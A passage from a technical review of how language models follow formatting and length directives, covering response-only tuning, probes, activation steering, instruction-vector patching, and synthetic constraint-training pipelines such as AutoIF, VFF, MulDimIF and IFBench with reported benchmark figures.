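Their tests without examples are more informative, and the results were mixed. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was the only model whose scores differed significantly between all the categories of template. Yet it reached 78% accuracy with the question "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper questions. Since all the sentences were grammatical, a model that judged their grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

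Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with such prompts. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. For the misleading prompts, they chose sentence pairs with opposite answers for the two tasks. In one pair, the first text says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the second says that a female rabbit is called a buck. The right answer is yes if the question is whether the two share many words, but no if it is whether the second follows from the first.

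This is close to the changed-directive test, except that the prompt changes the task instead of a constraint on form. People mostly did what the prompt asked. The instruction-tuned models T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do an inference task, judging whether one sentence followed from the other, whatever the question was. GPT-3.5 did the same to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but unevenly. For example, when the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, its answers still matched the inference task.

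The irrelevant prompts were a poor test because people, given a stray remark and no usable question, also defaulted to judging whether one sentence followed from the other. Webson and colleagues therefore consider this tendency in models more a desirable behavior than a flaw. People and models differed only on the misleading prompts.

These results show that a model could be instruction-tuned on dozens of datasets and still answer based on how the input looked instead of the question. They don't show that instruction tuning must have this effect, and GPT-4 did better. Webson and colleagues suggest that scale, better fine-tuning data or reinforcement learning from human feedback may be why, but OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4's training for them to tell.

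### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further than Kung and Peng by removing the instructions altogether. In response tuning, they replaced every instruction in the LIMA dataset with an empty string and trained on the responses. They also tried single-task tuning, with training pairs all drawn from one narrow domain, such as poems with their titles. Finally, they wrote three rules that adjust a base model's output without any training.

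They used AlpacaEval to compare each result with the same base model tuned on the full LIMA pairs. In AlpacaEval, a judge model picks the better of two answers, and the score is corrected for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| What the base model received | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
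| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not tested |

One possible explanation is that the responses revealed the instructions by repeating them. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses open by rephrasing the question. Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these openings and repeated the experiment on OLMo, and the win rate barely changed. Another possible explanation is that the base models had already seen instruction data in pretraining. The team couldn't rule this out for Llama 2, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, and OLMo's results were similar.

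Their own explanation is that the base model already matches answers to requests but gives all such answers too little probability. Suppose the prompt is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and the base model gives invented weights of 1 to continuing with more requests, 0.01 to a tiramisu recipe, and 0.00001 to a good answer to some other question, such as how to write a cover letter. It will almost always continue with more requests. If response tuning then multiplies the weight of every assistant-like answer by 1,000, whatever the prompt, the weights become 1, 10 and 0.01. The model now gives the recipe about 91% of the time, even though training has taught it nothing about which answer belongs to which request.

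This explanation requires the base model to rank the right answer above other answers, and Hewitt and colleagues tested whether it does. For random pairs of instructions, they compared the probability a model gave to an instruction's own response with the probability it gave to the other instruction's response. Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking in either model they tested. Llama-2-7B gave the right response the higher probability in 80.4% of cases before instruction tuning and 77.4% after, and the figures for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%.

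But a model can pass this ranking test without using a directive such as "three bullets", because the responses differ in topic. One might be about tiramisu and the other about cover letters. A harder test would compare two answers to the same question, one with three bullets and one with five. Response tuning has no directives in its data, so it can bring out compliance only where the base model already ranks the three-bullet answer higher.

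Single-task tuning raises a different problem for the idea that tuning teaches a style, because some models tuned on one task still answer other requests in an ordinary style. A model trained only on poems gave fairly ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The maths-trained model used its training format on questions that looked like maths problems and answered most others normally. However, parts of the training format often remained. Many of the maths model's answers to unrelated questions ended in four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. The chess-trained model produced almost nothing but chess games.

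This is mixed evidence that models learn to read directives. The models used the training format mostly for requests similar to the training ones, so even narrow tuning produced some conditional behaviour. But resemblance to the training prompts triggered the format, and the model added the hash signs even though nobody had asked for them.

The rule-based model shows most clearly how little it takes to win some of these comparisons. It multiplies two probabilities for each candidate token *w*, given the text so far *x*:

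p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The first rule makes ending the answer more likely as the answer gets longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, lowering "I" and "We", for instance, because base models often used these to begin a mistaken refusal. The third penalises tokens that the answer already contains. All three mattered: without the first, second or third, the win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4%, 16.3% and 14.3% respectively.

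None of these rules depends on the user's request. Anything in the output that fits the request must therefore come from the base model, which is good evidence that pretraining supplies the match between requests and answers. But the rules would also interfere with many directives. The first pushes towards a short answer whether the user wants 50 words or 500. The third makes each further bullet marker less likely, however many bullets the user asked for. A model can evidently win nearly a quarter of helpfulness comparisons against an instruction-tuned one even though two of its three rules interfere with directives about length and count.

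Hewitt and colleagues scored these models only on AlpacaEval, so the 43% for response tuning doesn't measure how often the model follows directives. The response-tuned model might follow most directives, or it might ignore them and win on prompts that contain none. Verifiable constraints are a harder test because good style doesn't count toward the score.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how superficial tuning is. They count as superficial whatever a base model can gain from retraining only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. They compared this with full alignment on maths, safety, toxicity and truthfulness, and concluded that alignment is "not entirely superficial". Their benchmarks don't cover directives, and their definition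 is open to dispute because the model may hold knowledge from pretraining in a form that the last layer can't reach.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* selects a tenth of an instruction dataset by how much each example, placed in the prompt, helps the base model with related examples. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the selected tenth of one dataset scored 4.88 on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, against 4.30 when trained on all of it. This fits LIMA's claim that a small, well-chosen set can be enough, but a general quality score can't show whether the model also got better at following directives.

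The most direct test is by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They replace the vague word "superficial" with a quantity of information. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the help of the model:

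C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The program can contain anything that adapts the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task needs was already in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team built many working ones, each of which sets an upper limit on the shortest program's length.

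IFEval was one of their tasks. They generated 37,000 training examples by having a model answer prompts with IFEval's types of constraint and keeping only the answers that passed the checking program. With this data, their best score for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute, was 68.5% starting from its pretrained weights and 26.6% starting from random ones. The difference is strong evidence that pretraining contributes a great deal to compliance. A model with no pretraining could presumably score 26.6% by meeting easy constraints such as avoiding commas.

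The pretrained model reached its best score with a program of about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes), far smaller than the 23.7 terabytes of text in Olmo's main pretraining stage. The program was five times the size of the one that gave the same model its best score on grade-school maths, although the two scores don't represent the same level of skill. With programs of 100,000 bits (about 12.5 kilobytes), the pretrained models scored far below their best on both tasks.

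Vergara-Browne and colleagues count these results in favour of the hypothesis, because megabytes are little compared with what pretraining used. They deliberately set no threshold below which an adaptation would count as superficial. For directives, the curve between program length and score is more useful than a verdict, because it suggests that a very short adaptation, such as a prompt with a few examples, achieves some of the possible compliance and that the rest takes considerably more data. Appendix E is compatible with that, since six examples could make LIMA noticeably better at following a requested structure and still leave it well short of what LLaMA was capable of.

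The team also measured models that their developers had already trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. For these, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score, so the later training had made compliance much easier to reach. It had also raised the best score, from 49.6% to 70.5% for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. But the developers of both models had included training data built on IFEval's constraints, which the team acknowledges may explain part of the effect. The team's own training examples also used the same constraint types as the test. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning those 25 types one by one, without any general ability to treat a new directive as a condition.

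## What happens inside a model when it follows a directive?

Researchers can't easily tell from a model's outputs alone whether it handles all directives in one general way or handles each type separately. They have therefore studied the numbers the model computes between receiving the prompt and writing the answer. They can inspect these numbers, copy them from one run into another, or change them and see how the output changes.

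### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of usually a few thousand numbers. Components called attention heads add information to it from earlier tokens but never from later ones, so the hidden state of "three" can't reflect that the next word is "bullets". After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

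A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which researchers collected hidden states while small models processed true and false statements, then trained a probe to tell the two apart. The probe worked best on the middle layers.

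A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) argues that high accuracy is unsurprising, because a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. It therefore compares its probe with a baseline that uses only surface features of the prompt. The probe's accuracy peaked at 0.97, only 17 points above that baseline.

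A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a hidden state while the model runs. If the output changes as intended, the vector can cause the behaviour, but the model may still use a different mechanism when it gets the directive in words.

### Copying an instruction into another run

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) looks for where a model stores an instruction. It uses short tasks that put the instruction first, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by an adjective. The full stop is the first token whose hidden state can reflect the whole instruction, and at that point the model hasn't yet seen the adjective.

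The team ran the model on the full prompt and saved the hidden state at the full stop. They then replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token, which left nothing to indicate whether the answer to "cold" should be "hot" or "colder". They ran this shortened prompt again, but overwrote the filler's hidden state with the saved one, a step called patching. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the saved state must have contained information about the task. The team calls these states instruction vectors.

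Patching two layers at once usually helped more than the two separate effects added together:

effect(layers *i* and *j*) ≥ effect(layer *i*) + effect(layer *j*).

In the 1-billion-parameter models, patching layers 3 and 7 together had a strong effect on the question of whether an animal can fly, although patching either alone did much less. A plausible reason is that a patch at layer 7 comes too late to affect whatever the query's tokens do in earlier layers. A patch at layer 3 is early enough, but it lacks anything the model would later have added from the instruction's other words, which the shortened prompt omits.

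The main measure exaggerates this pattern. It is the reciprocal of the answer's rank, so moving from 100th to 10th place adds 0.09, while moving from 10th to first adds 0.9. Two patches with independent effects could therefore appear to reinforce each other. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the raw scores the model gives to tokens, so the measure can't fully explain it.

Researchers who study model internals often assume that a model stores each concept as a direction in its hidden states, and that the combined effect of several components is the sum of their separate effects. The first assumption held here, since a linear probe distinguished the tasks with over 98% accuracy across many rephrasings. But the effects were not additive, so testing layer 3 alone would underestimate its importance, and a steering vector for one layer may capture only part of an instruction.

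Patching can't show how much the model relies on these states in an ordinary run, because the query's tokens can normally also draw on the instruction's own words. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) suggests that this direct route matters only up to a certain layer. In several Llama models, patching the instruction's keyword after that layer rarely changed the answer, presumably because the information had already moved to other tokens.

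These tasks have one-word answers, so they are quite different from "three bullets". The closest case is the flying task, which ends with a directive on format: "Print 'yes' or 'no'." The team traced which tokens contributed most to the right answer and found that the first full stop contributed more than the one after the directive. The instruction vector for this task therefore seems to hold mainly the question. The experiment provides little evidence about where the model keeps the format requirement.

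### Producing the behaviour without the words

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, worked with directives of the kind IFEval uses. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the directive, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for valid JSON. With h for the hidden state of the prompt's last token at a chosen layer, the vector is the average difference over N pairs:

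v = (1/N) × Σ (h with the directive − h without it).

Averaging over many questions cancels most of the differences between them. The team then added the vector to the hidden states of every token at one layer while the model answered new questions. For format directives, they set the vector's strength so that the hidden state moved as far in its direction as it does on average when the prompt contains the directive.

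Researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 163 IFEval prompts about format, including lower case, quotation marks and answers in a given language. With the directive deleted from the prompt, the models met the constraint about 10% of the time, mostly by accident. Adding a steering vector to the model's activations raised this to about 30%. Since the prompts were otherwise the same, the vector must carry some of the directive's effect. It carries only part, because the written directive alone achieved between 60% and 90%. Using both was noticeably better than the written directive alone in two of the four models.

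To control length, the team built a vector from prompts that asked for a brief answer. Without the vector, one model wrote a film plot in 15 sentences and 324 words. With it, the plot took 3 sentences and 81 words at a strength of 20, and one sentence and 23 words at a strength of 40. The same vector made models comply more often with "at most *n* sentences" for every *n* from 1 to 5. But the team used one vector for all five limits, so it shortened answers without distinguishing a limit of three sentences from a limit of five.

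Adding the vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely instead of less likely. Stolfo and colleagues suppressed the word by computing the vector for *including* it and subtracting that vector. The average difference at the last token seems to record which word the directive mentions much more strongly than the "not". Models often obey such bans when they are in the prompt, so the negation must take effect in some way that this average misses.

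GPT-4o also rated how well each response answered the original question. Steering without the written directive lowered quality slightly more than adding the directive as text did, and in a few cases the model repeated itself or wrote nonsense.

### Taking the vector apart

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Researchers guess what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 800 prompts with and without an instruction and picked the features that the instruction most consistently activated.

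One such feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Translate the sentence to French" but also to ordinary prose, including mentions of a speech translated from Yiddish and a book translated from Russian. The feature seems to represent the topic of translation, whether or not anyone has asked for a translation. This fits the view that instruction tuning reuses representations learned in pretraining. It also means that an active feature is poor evidence that the model is about to comply.

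He et al. conclude that an instruction needs a set of features rather than a single one. They steered the model with 15 features at once, although the words most closely tied to the 14th and 15th had no clear connection to translation. The number of features is also hard to interpret, because sparse autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features. A steering vector from one phrasing hardly worked for a paraphrase, so they selected features that stayed active across six phrasings, some in other languages.

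### Which constraints steering can produce

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version of the same test in *RealControlBench*. They derived steering directions from 100 questions with and without a directive, then gave three models 200 new questions with no directive. A response counted only if a program confirmed that it met the constraint and a judge model rated it coherent and adequate as an answer. The table gives the best result of any steering method, with the range for a plain written directive in the last column.

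| Constraint | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Directive in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 89.5% | 82.5% | 89% | 88.5–97.5% |
| Exactly one sentence | 71% | 29% | 13% | 86–94% |
| No commas | 31% | 33% | 63.5% | 91–95% |
| Last sentence is a question | 15.5% | 3.5% | 6% | 89–94% |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.5–97.5% |

Even these results overstate how well steering works, because Cai and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each constraint on the same 200 questions they used to test it. Steering did not make Qwen more likely to end its answers with a question, which it did in 15.5% of answers with steering and 16% without.

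The fixed ending is the most informative failure. Stolfo and colleagues also struggled with closing sentences and blamed the averaging, because their prompts asked for a different sentence each time. Here the sentence never changed, and steering still failed every time. A likelier explanation is that these methods push the model in the same direction throughout the answer. That suits lower case, which applies to every word, but a closing sentence requires the model to write normally and then switch to the required sentence at the end. This explanation is incomplete, because a ban on commas also applies throughout the answer, and steering enforced it far less reliably than lower case.

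The same benchmark shows that accurate probes don't guarantee successful steering. One method trains a probe on each of Qwen's 1,152 attention heads and steers through the 48 best. For the fixed ending, the probes on 650 heads were right on all 40 validation prompts, yet steering never produced the sentence. Cai and colleagues suspect that the probes detect superficial traces of the directive's wording. The prompts differ only in whether they contain a directive, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting almost any trace of the extra words.

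In Gemma, a single sparse-autoencoder feature achieved 84.5% on lower case but only 5% on commas, where other methods reached 63.5%. He and colleagues' conclusion that one feature is too few therefore holds only for some directives. Lower case seems to have an unusually compact representation.

### Predicting compliance before the answer

The probes discussed so far distinguish prompts with a directive from prompts without one. *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe with a harder task. Every prompt contained a directive, and the probe had to predict from the hidden states, before the model had written anything, whether the response would comply.

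The measure was AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of directive, but close to 0.5 on new types of directive. The probe had therefore not found a general signal that an answer would comply.

Moving the hidden states along the probe's direction raised compliance a little, so the direction has some causal influence. But Heo and colleagues found that it was more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or the directive. It may partly reflect whether the directive is worded in a way the model handles well. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success at tasks from the same point just before the answer, includes a second predictor that uses only the number of words in the prompt, which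 is a useful check for this kind of problem.

### What tuning changes

Bigoulaeva and colleagues compared OLMo 2 models after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. The base models already had instruction vectors. Probes could separate the tasks in their hidden states, and patching two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of patching each alone. In the tuned models, the useful states were spread over more layers. For the antonym task, the best combinations mostly included one of the first two layers in the base model and one of the last two in the tuned models.

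The team also traced which attention heads carried information from the end of the instruction to the answer. Different instructions used nearly the same heads in early layers and increasingly different ones in later layers. From this they infer that the instruction vector selects which later parts of the model process the query. They say that base models build the vector, but that it can't do this selecting without instruction tuning. That claim seems stronger than the evidence, because they traced only 1-billion-parameter models, followed only the tokens each head attends to most, and didn't intervene on the heads to check that they are necessary.

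Steering experiments give some independent support for the idea that tuning reuses mechanisms the base model already has. Stolfo and colleagues took format vectors from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 and added them to the base versions, which raised compliance. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these vectors worked better than vectors from the base model. A base model must therefore already be able to respond to such a vector, and tuning seems to make the model better at forming it from the words of the directive.

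A natural way for tuning to make a model follow a directive would be to increase its attention to the instruction's words. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a method called SpotLight, which holds a set share of the model's attention on the instruction while it writes. This improves compliance, though too much emphasis can make the text worse. To find out whether instruction tuning itself works by increasing attention, researchers would need to compare base and tuned models.

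Across a broader set of models, tuning affects behaviour quite selectively. *SkillEval* (2026) estimated 100 skills from benchmark answers for 81 pairs of base and tuned models. On average, 38 skills rose and 36 fell by more than a hundredth. Only 14 differences were statistically significant, and 11 of those were gains, mostly in following instructions.

### One mechanism or many skills?

Models do not seem to have a single internal mechanism for following instructions. If they did, a probe for compliance should work on new types of directive, but Heo and colleagues' probe did not. Steering should also succeed or fail on most constraints together, but in RealControlBench its success within a single model ranged from nearly 90% to zero, depending on the constraint. Models' behaviour is also uneven. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five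 models with up to 20 constraints and concluded that compliance is "not a monolithic capability", since it varied with the type, number and position of the constraints.

These results do not rule out a shared mechanism. A linear probe detects only what lies along one direction, and the patching results suggest that instructions work through several layers in combination. Steering bypasses the stage where the model processes the directive, so its failures are better evidence of how the model carries out a directive than of how it recognises one. Written directives succeeded at least 86% of the time on all five constraints in RealControlBench, including the one that steering could never produce.

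The evidence fits a mixed account better than either extreme. Models seem to take in different instructions through much the same early layers, gather the result at the instruction's end, and then carry them out through more specialised parts. SpotLight's gains also support this account, because one change in attention helps without being designed for any particular constraint. The main weakness is that the best evidence for the shared stage comes from tasks like antonyms and animal colours, while the best evidence for separate skills comes from constraints on form. If the account holds for directives, training a model to write in lower case could help it register other directives, but would do little to teach it to end on a particular sentence.

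## Which training examples make compliance carry over to new constraints?

Developers can't write training examples for every directive a user might give. If models carry out different constraints through partly separate skills, as the steering results suggest, it matters which constraints go into training and how far their effect extends. A model trained on "exactly three bullets" might follow that directive on a new question and still fail at "exactly nine bullets", or at a new kind of directive, such as alternating questions with statements. Improvement on new questions with familiar constraints is the easiest to get, and it is weak evidence that the model will handle new numbers or new kinds of directive.

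### From a request to a checked example

People can write compliant responses by hand, as LIMA's developers did for their six format examples, but this is slow, and people make mistakes on complicated constraints. Developers usually take an ordinary request, add a constraint, have a model write several responses, and check each one with a program. The responses that pass go into the SFT data with their prompts. Developers can also pair a passing response with a failing one to the same prompt for DPO.

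Each constraint needs its own checking program, and a faulty program lets non-compliant responses into the data. In *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoIF, a method in which a model writes the programs as well. It starts from a small set of hand-written constraints with one condition each, which a model rewrites into many more. For every constraint, the model then writes several checking programs and several test cases, each a sample response paired with its correct verdict.

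Nobody has confirmed that these functions and test cases are correct, so AutoIF checks them against each other. It keeps a function only if it runs and gives the expected verdict on more than half of the test cases, and it keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions give the verdict it expects. The functions and test cases could still match each other but misrepresent the instruction, so the model also translates each function back into a written instruction, and a separate classifier compares that with the original. AutoIF drops the constraint if the two contradict each other.

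AutoIF then adds the surviving constraints to real user queries from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The model writes responses, and AutoIF keeps those that pass more than half of the checking functions. In one example, a user asks whether the model is familiar with the Occupational English Test (OET), and the response must be under 20 characters, so "Yes." passes but "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." fails. Finally, to catch absurd combinations such as a news article in two words, the model rates how well each query, constraint and response fit together on a scale from 1 to 10, and AutoIF removes anything below 8.

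Most of these checks are majority votes among the outputs of a single model, so a misreading that the functions and tests share can get through. The filters still seem to account for most of the gain. With all of them in place, Qwen2-7B rose from 43.6% to 46.6% on IFEval (the share of prompts with every constraint met, under loose scoring). Without any of them it reached only 44.4%. The mutual check between functions and test cases mattered most, since removing it alone lowered the score by 1.6 points. Results improved as the filter on responses got stricter, peaked when responses had to pass 80% of the functions, and got worse at 100%, where less data remained.

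In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) work backwards from a finished response. They have a model describe constraints that the response already meets, then add these to the prompt. A script sets the length constraints, because models are poor at judging length. This produces few unrealistic prompts, since at least one response is known to satisfy the constraints. However, some of the constraints may describe what a model would have written anyway, and by the mutual-information argument these would do little to teach a model to read them. They used the prompts for reinforcement learning and didn't train on the original responses.

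### What AutoIF's examples taught

AutoIF's pairs can be used for SFT and two versions of DPO. In the offline version, the pairs come from the model that supervised the data's construction. In the online version, the model being trained writes responses, the functions score them, and the pairs are drawn from the scored responses. Dong and colleagues tried all three methods on Qwen2-7B, once with a larger Qwen model as supervisor and once with GPT-4. They also used FollowBench, a test with more open-ended constraints, where a strong model judges the responses.

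| Training of Qwen2-7B | IFEval, Qwen2-72B supervising | IFEval, GPT-4 supervising | FollowBench, Qwen2-72B supervising | FollowBench, GPT-4 supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.6 | 43.6 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| SFT, then offline DPO | 44.7 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 46.6 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 55.7 |

With GPT-4 supervising, the full sequence added 15.9 points on IFEval, five times as much as with Qwen2-72B. On FollowBench, the results with the two supervisors were within a point of each other, with Qwen2-72B, the weaker supervisor, slightly ahead. The advantage of GPT-4's data therefore seems mostly limited to the kind of constraint IFEval tests. Quantity may also explain part of the IFEval difference, because the GPT-4 run produced 25,000 SFT examples and 15,000 pairs, compared with 10,000 and 4,000 for the Qwen2-72B run.

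One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote constraints similar to IFEval's. Dong and colleagues searched the training data for word sequences from the test and for rephrased test prompts, and found very little contamination. But this kind of search can miss types of constraint that appear in both, because a training prompt that bans commas in a recipe shares almost no wording with a test prompt that bans them in a cover letter.

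In the same experiments, training Qwen2-7B on ShareGPT conversations alone lowered its strict IFEval score from 37.7% to 30.9%, while SFT on AutoIF's data raised it to 40.7%. So instruction tuning on real conversations can make a model worse at following verifiable constraints, presumably because those conversations mostly teach it a default style.

Models that already comply well gain less. LLaMA3-70B-Instruct improved only from 77.8% to 80.2% on strict scoring after SFT on data it had produced itself. This training required no stronger model and hardly any human writing.

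### Large gains on the training constraints

Two other projects show how much larger the gain is on a dataset's own constraints than on IFEval's.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, built a dataset called VFF from about 60 constraint templates. Each template has slots for values, such as the name of a language, and a Python function that checks the response. The team added one to three constraints to each question from the Alpaca dataset, then had the model write four responses per prompt. They trained the model by SFT on the responses that passed, then by DPO on pairs of passing and failing responses. They did this for three rounds, increasing the number of constraints per prompt from one to three and collecting new responses each round.

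In the first round, LLaMA-3-8B's compliance with single constraints rose from 59.8% before training to 61.2% after SFT alone, 63.3% after DPO alone, and 78.0% after SFT followed by DPO. On prompts with three constraints, SFT alone slightly lowered compliance, from 16.7% to 15.2%. The model therefore learned little from imitating compliant responses until DPO added non-compliant ones, though the experiment doesn't explain why DPO needed SFT first.

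In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) put more effort into varying how a prompt states its constraints. Some prompts list the constraints as numbered points, others include them in ordinary sentences, and others give three worked examples that obey the same types of constraint before making the request. The constraints cover content, format, language and length. GPT-4o added them step by step and looked for conflicts, then human annotators reviewed all 9,106 prompts and the checking code. The team trained on 7,906 of the prompts with RLVR, using the number of constraints met as the reward.

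Before training, compliance varied with how the prompt presented the constraints. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied fully with 40.3% of prompts that included worked examples and 32.3% of those that wove the constraints into sentences. After training, the figures were 89.0% and 84.3%. A model trained only on constraints stated as lists could be weaker at following constraints written into sentences, which is how people usually write them.

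The next table compares gains on each project's own test with gains on IFEval under strict scoring. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which the model met every constraint, and the VFF column uses prompts with one constraint.

| Dataset and training | Model | Own test | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFF, SFT then DPO | LLaMA-3-8B | 60.4 → 85.6 | 68.2 → 68.5 |
| VFF, SFT then DPO | Mistral-7B | 52.2 → 61.9 | 40.9 → 37.5 |
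| VFF, SFT then DPO | LLaMA-2-7B | 50.9 → 57.6 | 31.4 → 40.5 |
| MulDimIF, RLVR | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2 → 88.1 | 70.8 → 79.1 |
| MulDimIF, RLVR | Qwen3-14B | 60.0 → 86.4 | 86.1 → 87.1 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that their method generalises well to IFEval. LLaMA-3-8B gained 25 points on VFF but only 0.3 on IFEval, and Mistral-7B's IFEval score fell. LLaMA-2-7B improved by nine points on IFEval, but the same training also raised its score on InfoBench, a general test of instruction following, from 13 to 70. The other models scored above 70 on InfoBench before this training. LLaMA-2-7B's low starting score suggests a more basic problem, which the training may have fixed.

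Training with RLVR on MulDimIF carried over better, at least for Llama 3.1 8B, though the model's gain on IFEval was still only about a sixth of its gain on the project's own test. Qwen3-14B had less room to improve on IFEval. Comparing the two projects doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because their constraints, models and prompts also differ.

### A test with constraints kept out of training

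*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark built at the Allen Institute for AI to test models on constraints they hadn't practised. It has 58 constraint types that don't occur in IFEval. The team collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills, keeping only those that a short Python function can check. One constraint is "Maintain a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences". Others require the model to use a minimum number of different coordinating conjunctions or to copy part of the prompt.

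Each of the test's 300 prompts combines one or two of these constraints with an unreleased user request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. Annotators checked that each request was compatible with its constraints. Like IFEval, the test has a strict and a loose score.

For training, the team wrote a separate set of 29 constraint types called IFTrain. These cover simpler operations, such as copying a span of the input with or without an edit, in the hope that a model could combine them to meet constraints it hadn't seen. The team added IFEval's 25 types, widened the range of values they could take, and attached up to five or six constraints to each request from an existing SFT dataset. They used a list of known conflicts to avoid combining contradictory constraints. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

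They trained with RLVR, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses and the checking functions score them. GRPO compares each score with the average for that prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullets and 4 of the 16 responses comply, each earning a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each compliant response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all 16 comply, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

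The main results are for Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of its training.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Original final model | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| DPO version with RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

The text of the paper gives 45.9 for the last IFBench score where the tables have 44.6. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

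After SFT, the model met IFEval's constraints most of the time and IFBench's about a fifth of the time. RLVR on constraints added 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench, even though none of IFBench's constraint types were in the training data. The IFBench gain is much better evidence of carry-over than VFF gives. It was uneven, with scores rising from 7.0 to 48.1 on constraints about words but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on constraints about counting.

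Each stage used its own data, and the last row's training included a large set of prompts built specifically to teach constraints, so we can't use the table to rank SFT, DPO and RLVR. These four rows don't show how an SFT run on the same prompts would have done.

### Which features of the data helped

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data in several ways, mostly starting from the DPO version of Tülu 3.

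Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. A likely reason is that a model can easily meet one constraint by accident, such as some of IFEval's word limits, but is much less likely to meet five at once without using the prompt.

The range of values also mattered. In one run, the team trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20, separating the ranges for other constraints in a similar way. Scores were consistently lower than when training and test used the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the same range, and often better. The model evidently learned something about particular numbers, or at least numbers of a certain size, as well as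 about the constraint in general, which bears on the problem of separating "three" from "bullets".

Pyatkin and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar constraint types by training on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores changed much less. Training on a constraint type therefore helps most with that type, and adding more IFEval types is a poor way to prepare a model for IFBench. The researchers still conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints is better for generalisation.

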